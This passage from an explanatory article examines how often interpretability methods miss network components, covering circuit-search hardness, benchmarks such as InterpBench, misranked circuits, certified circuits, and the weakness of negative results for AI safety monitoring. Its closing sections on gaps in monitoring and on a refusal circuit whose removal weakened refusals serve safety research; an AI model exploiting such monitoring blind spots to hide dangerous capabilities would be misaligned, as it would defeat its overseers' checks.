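|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 18 | 69% | 6.4% |
| Either of two independent tests | 64 | 36 | 64% | 4.0% |
| Both of two independent tests | 16 | 0.4 | 98% | 8.5% |
| Either of two tests with a shared blind spot | 48 | 36 | 57% | 5.7% |

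The last row assumes that half of the components with the capability cannot pass either test, perhaps because both tests cut off inputs those components need. Each test passes 80 per cent of the other half, so its sensitivity is still 40 per cent, but adding the second test raises the total only to 48 per cent. More tests of this kind would keep adding false positives and could never raise the total above 50 per cent. A second test is most useful when it misses components for different reasons than the first, as a removal test often does after an isolation test.

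How many misses to accept depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false positive. In this example, adding a second independent test and accepting components that pass either one avoids 24 misses but adds about 18 false positives. Ignoring the effort of running it, the second test is worthwhile if a miss does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a false positive. If a false positive wastes a week and a miss only means that someone studies a different component, one test may be enough.

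### Why no search tries every component

The example starts with a list of candidates, which researchers do not usually have. GPT-2 Small, a language model that many interpretability researchers use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its 144 heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

Every practical method tries only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets of a network's parts, and it misses any component it never tries. If a search proposes half of the components that have a capability and 40 per cent of those pass the test, the overall sensitivity is only 20 per cent.

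A common shortcut is to start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, keeping a part only if its removal spoils the output. This takes 144 tests for 144 heads, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a small network where it fails. Three units each hold a copy of the input x, a number between 0 and 1, and the network's output is unit 1 minus unit 2 plus unit 3, which equals x. Unit 3 alone would give the same output. But removing unit 1 or unit 3 gives 0, and removing unit 2 gives 2x, so the search keeps all three. To find that unit 3 is enough, it would have to remove units 1 and 2 together.

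Better search methods can't remove this problem entirely. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, in networks made of ordinary neurons, it is NP-hard to find a circuit below a given size that produces the same output as the full network on a single input. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Making the network shallower does not generally help, and many versions of the problem are hard to solve even approximately. These are worst-case results, so circuits might be easier to find in trained networks.

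Some related problems are easier. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one essential part, along with any number of unnecessary ones. A researcher can put the parts in order and use binary search to find a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit. With 144 heads, this takes about eight tests. It identifies one essential head, but the circuit around it may still be most of the network.

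### Networks whose components people know

Measuring a miss rate requires networks whose components are already known. The tool Tracr can supply them because it compiles short programs into transformers, setting the weights so that particular heads and layers carry out particular steps. But most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, so a method that works on them might not work on a network that learned its weights.

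Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits while looking more like ordinary networks. They assigned each step of a program to a part of a new transformer, which then had to meet three requirements:

- It gives the right answers.
- When the researchers replace an assigned part's activations with those from another input, the output changes as the program's output would under the same replacement.
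- When they do this to an unassigned part, the output stays the same.

Networks trained without the last requirement still gave the right answers, but their unassigned parts also affected the output, so the intended circuit was only part of the mechanism.

Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. Each method has a setting that controls how many connections it keeps, and keeping more raises both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. They plotted sensitivity against the false-positive rate and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a method that perfectly separates the circuit's connections from the rest and 0.5 for guessing.

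ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, did significantly better than three of the other methods, but not EAP-IG, which estimates the effects from gradients averaged over several points. Earlier researchers had found no clear difference between ACDC and the mask-training method of Cao and colleagues, but they had compared them mainly on circuits that people had traced by hand. On networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better.

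The InterpBench models resemble ordinary networks in some ways. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the distribution of weights was similar to that of an ordinary trained network, and ACDC's results on InterpBench and ordinary networks were more alike than its results on compiled and ordinary networks. But each InterpBench model performs only one small task, whereas a language model performs many.

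Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not find accurate circuits in the largest language models. This is less certain for methods that rely on gradients. Training left these networks with very small gradients, which may be why two of these methods did poorly, and ordinary models may not have this problem.

A good result on InterpBench is only weak evidence of a low miss rate elsewhere, because its circuits are built in. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research. The hard-coded circuits met the ideal criteria, while those researchers had found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Built-in circuits are probably easier to find, so miss rates measured on them are likely to be too low.

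The sparse language model built by Korznikov and colleagues learned from stories instead of a program, so it is closer to ordinary models in that respect. But the researchers know only its units, not which ones a given prediction depends on, so they can't use it to measure how much of a circuit a method misses.

Its neurons are also unusually easy to interpret. A language model described what activated each neuron, then used the description to guess which new examples would activate it. Its guesses were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

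### Miss rates in an ordinary language model

The true components of ordinary models aren't known, so researchers use components that people have traced by hand instead. The best-known example is the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and testing circuits, compared the 15 highest-ranked parts from each of six search methods with 15 attention heads from this circuit. The best method found 10 of the 15 heads, two related methods found 9 each, and the others found 5, 2 and 0. If the hand-traced circuit is correct, the methods missed between 33 and 100 per cent of these heads.

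ACDC, one of the best methods on InterpBench, found only two heads, partly because the comparison required a fixed number of parts, while ACDC normally chooses how many connections to keep. A miss rate measured on one benchmark, under one set of rules, may not apply to another.

CD-T, the method that found no heads, ranked mostly MLP layers highest, yet its full circuit reproduced the behaviour well. CD-T might have found another way the network does the task. But its full circuit contains many more than 15 parts, so the known heads may appear further down the ranking. The hand-traced circuit might also be incomplete, since researchers inferred it from experiments rather than building it into the network.

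Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, on this task, every combination of search method and score misses some heads, but they do not all miss the same ones. Using several combinations should therefore reduce the number of misses. Letting one method return more parts may not be enough. In *S^3martCirc* (2026), optimisation-based search methods recovered much less of the known circuit than the study's own method, even when they could select up to 200 parts.

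### When a worse circuit scores higher

A search can also find a good circuit and then discard it because a worse one scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. On one set of prompts, they measured faithfulness as how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's. On another set, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network. They counted a pair as misranked when the more faithful circuit matched fewer of the network's answers.

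They made the circuits by replacing parts of a known or hand-traced circuit with other parts, so no search method could have caused the errors. When they filled in the missing signals with activations from other prompts, they found misrankings in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs on ten InterpBench models and 4.4 to 7.8 per cent on four language-model tasks. When they used zeros instead, the rate reached 70 per cent on two InterpBench models and 53 per cent on a task about which years come later. They also compared circuits that four search methods had returned for the language-model tasks, and found misrankings in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs using activations from other prompts.

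The two measures will naturally disagree sometimes, because a small change in probabilities can change the answer when the top two answers are almost equally likely, and a large change may leave it the same when one answer is much more likely than the rest. The results from setting activations to zero may also overstate the problem on InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing parts outside the known circuits affected the output, but replacing those parts' activations with averages did not.

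To test whether the replacement values were responsible, Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact network's signals in 100 persistent misrankings. This corrected 96 of them. They had selected these cases, so 96 per cent is not an estimate for misrankings in general, but it is good evidence that replacement values contribute. When they do, a more thorough search will not prevent the miss, because the score will still rank the worse circuit higher.

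### Circuits with proofs

Researchers can also look for circuits whose properties they can prove. Hadad and colleagues did this for four small image networks. Let f_G be the output of the full network and f_C the output of the circuit. Their first guarantee is that

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a distance ε of some chosen images, where δ is the largest difference they allow. An ordinary test checks only a sample of inputs, while the proof covers every input in the region. To obtain it, the researchers feed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and a verification program calculates how far apart the outputs can be. A second guarantee covers every value that the disabled parts could take over a range of inputs, so the result does not depend on one choice of replacement value.

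The table shows the first guarantee. The last column gives the share of circuits from an ordinary search that also met it.

| Network's task | Parts | Ordinary search | Search with proof | Ordinary circuits that met the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
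| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 46.5% |

The second guarantee took up to 90 minutes. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger than the others, but each proof covered small changes to just three images. In the digit network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01 gave circuits averaging 16 neurons. Allowing changes of up to 0.05 gave circuits with 29 of the 31 neurons, which barely narrows down where the capability is.

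A proof that one circuit works does not rule out others. In one of the toy examples from Hadad and colleagues, a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₂. One part computes x₂ directly. A second computes x₁ and a third computes whether the bits differ, and these two results together also determine x₂. A researcher could prove that the second and third parts work as a pair and that neither works alone, yet still miss the first part, which is enough by itself.

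Another of their proofs comes closer to showing absence. If disabling a set of parts breaks the behaviour, and adding parts to a working circuit never does, then every working circuit must include at least one part from that set, which Hadad and colleagues call a blocking set. This rules out every circuit made only from other parts, including untested ones. They used these sets to calculate the smallest possible size of a working circuit, but only in the digit network, for one image at a time, and with sets of up to three parts.

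Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove a different property in larger models, including GPT-2 Small: that small changes to the examples used in the search will not change the circuit. They delete each example with probability p, run an existing search method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a part only if they can be confident that the search would select it in more than a share τ of such runs. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the part then stays in the circuit after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

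r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1.17, which rounds to 1, so the guarantee covers one change. The procedure needs only about 2.4 times as much compute as a single search, because the runs share most of their computation. On the task with Mary and John, the resulting circuit answered every prompt correctly with 13 per cent of the connections, while the circuit from the ordinary search needed 30 per cent.

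This guarantee can increase the number of misses, because the procedure leaves out every part that the search selects inconsistently. If two connections are interchangeable and the search selects each in half of the runs, the final circuit will contain neither, even if the network uses both. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

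Other researchers use a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses one to check whether a small extracted circuit makes the same decisions as a written program for every input in a stated range. The paper does not try to verify whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) concludes that methods for proving how a model or circuit behaves still work only on small models. It also concludes that networks with built-in circuits remain the clearest way to check whether a search found the right parts.

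### Uses that can tolerate misses

A researcher who wants an example to study needs only one component. In the invented example, about 1 candidate in 17 passes, and the researcher can check the passes for false positives and ignore the failures. One confirmed component is also enough to show that a network has a capability, however many others the test missed.

Someone looking for a part to edit can also accept misses, provided the edit works. But finding a part that passes a test does not guarantee that editing it will work. *CircuitKIT* compared training only the parts a search ranked highest with training the same number of random parts. Across 16 combinations of search method and model, the average difference in accuracy was close to zero.

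Another of its experiments looked for the circuit that makes a small chat model refuse harmful requests. When the rest of the model used activations from harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85 per cent of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When the rest was set to zero, the model was less inclined to refuse harmful requests than the full model was to refuse harmless ones. Anyone editing a model should therefore test the edited model instead of relying on the component's score.

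Fewer misses are acceptable in pruning, because engineers delete the lowest-scoring parts and a miss may mean deleting something the model needs. *CircuitKIT* describes a test in which researchers removed 30 per cent of a language model's parts and then gave it yes-or-no questions. With one search method's scores, the model kept 98.6 per cent of its original accuracy. With EAP-IG's scores, it kept 57.1 per cent, not much better than the 51.9 per cent after random deletion. This was a single run on one model.

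### Uses that cannot tolerate misses

A claim that a model lacks a capability depends entirely on failures to find it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model contains a dangerous component. If the search and test together have a sensitivity of 40 per cent, meaning they would find the component 40 per cent of the time if it were there, and never produce a false positive, then finding nothing lowers the probability to 37.5 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take a sensitivity of about 99 per cent, or nine independent tests with a sensitivity of 40 per cent each.

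Confirming that an edit has completely removed a capability is harder still. Suppose the researcher in the first example disables all 58 components that passed and reruns the test. The test may find nothing even though 60 components with the capability remain, because the edit removed the ones it could detect. Testing the whole model's behaviour is a better check, because it can reveal the capability even if no remaining component passes the test on its own.

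### Relying on the tests for safety claims

Sharkey and colleagues hope that understanding networks' internals will help people monitor AI systems for reasoning related to dangerous behaviour and predict what the systems will do in new situations. The best argument for using component tests for this is that they can catch problems other tests miss. If output tests would reveal 80 per cent of dangerous capabilities and an independent component test 40 per cent, together they would reveal 88 per cent. A confirmed pass would also be a reason to act, even if the test misses most components. Waiting for proofs would mean giving up this evidence, since the proofs of behaviour described here cover networks with at most 72 parts.

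The best argument against accepting misses is that safety claims are usually claims that something is absent, and nobody knows how often these tests miss components in large models. Miss rates have been measured only in small networks or a few hand-traced circuits, and they vary widely between methods. The 88 per cent figure also holds only if the two tests err independently, which is hard to check. Hadad and colleagues consider guarantees essential because circuit discovery is linked to safety and small changes to the input can make a circuit stop matching the network.

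Component tests are more useful for warning that a model may be dangerous than for showing that it is safe. To support a claim that a model lacks a particular capability, a developer could train copies of the model to have a known version of that capability, hidden in different places and forms, and report how often the test detects it. The test might still miss other forms of the capability, but the detection rate would help measure how strongly a negative result suggests that the capability is absent.
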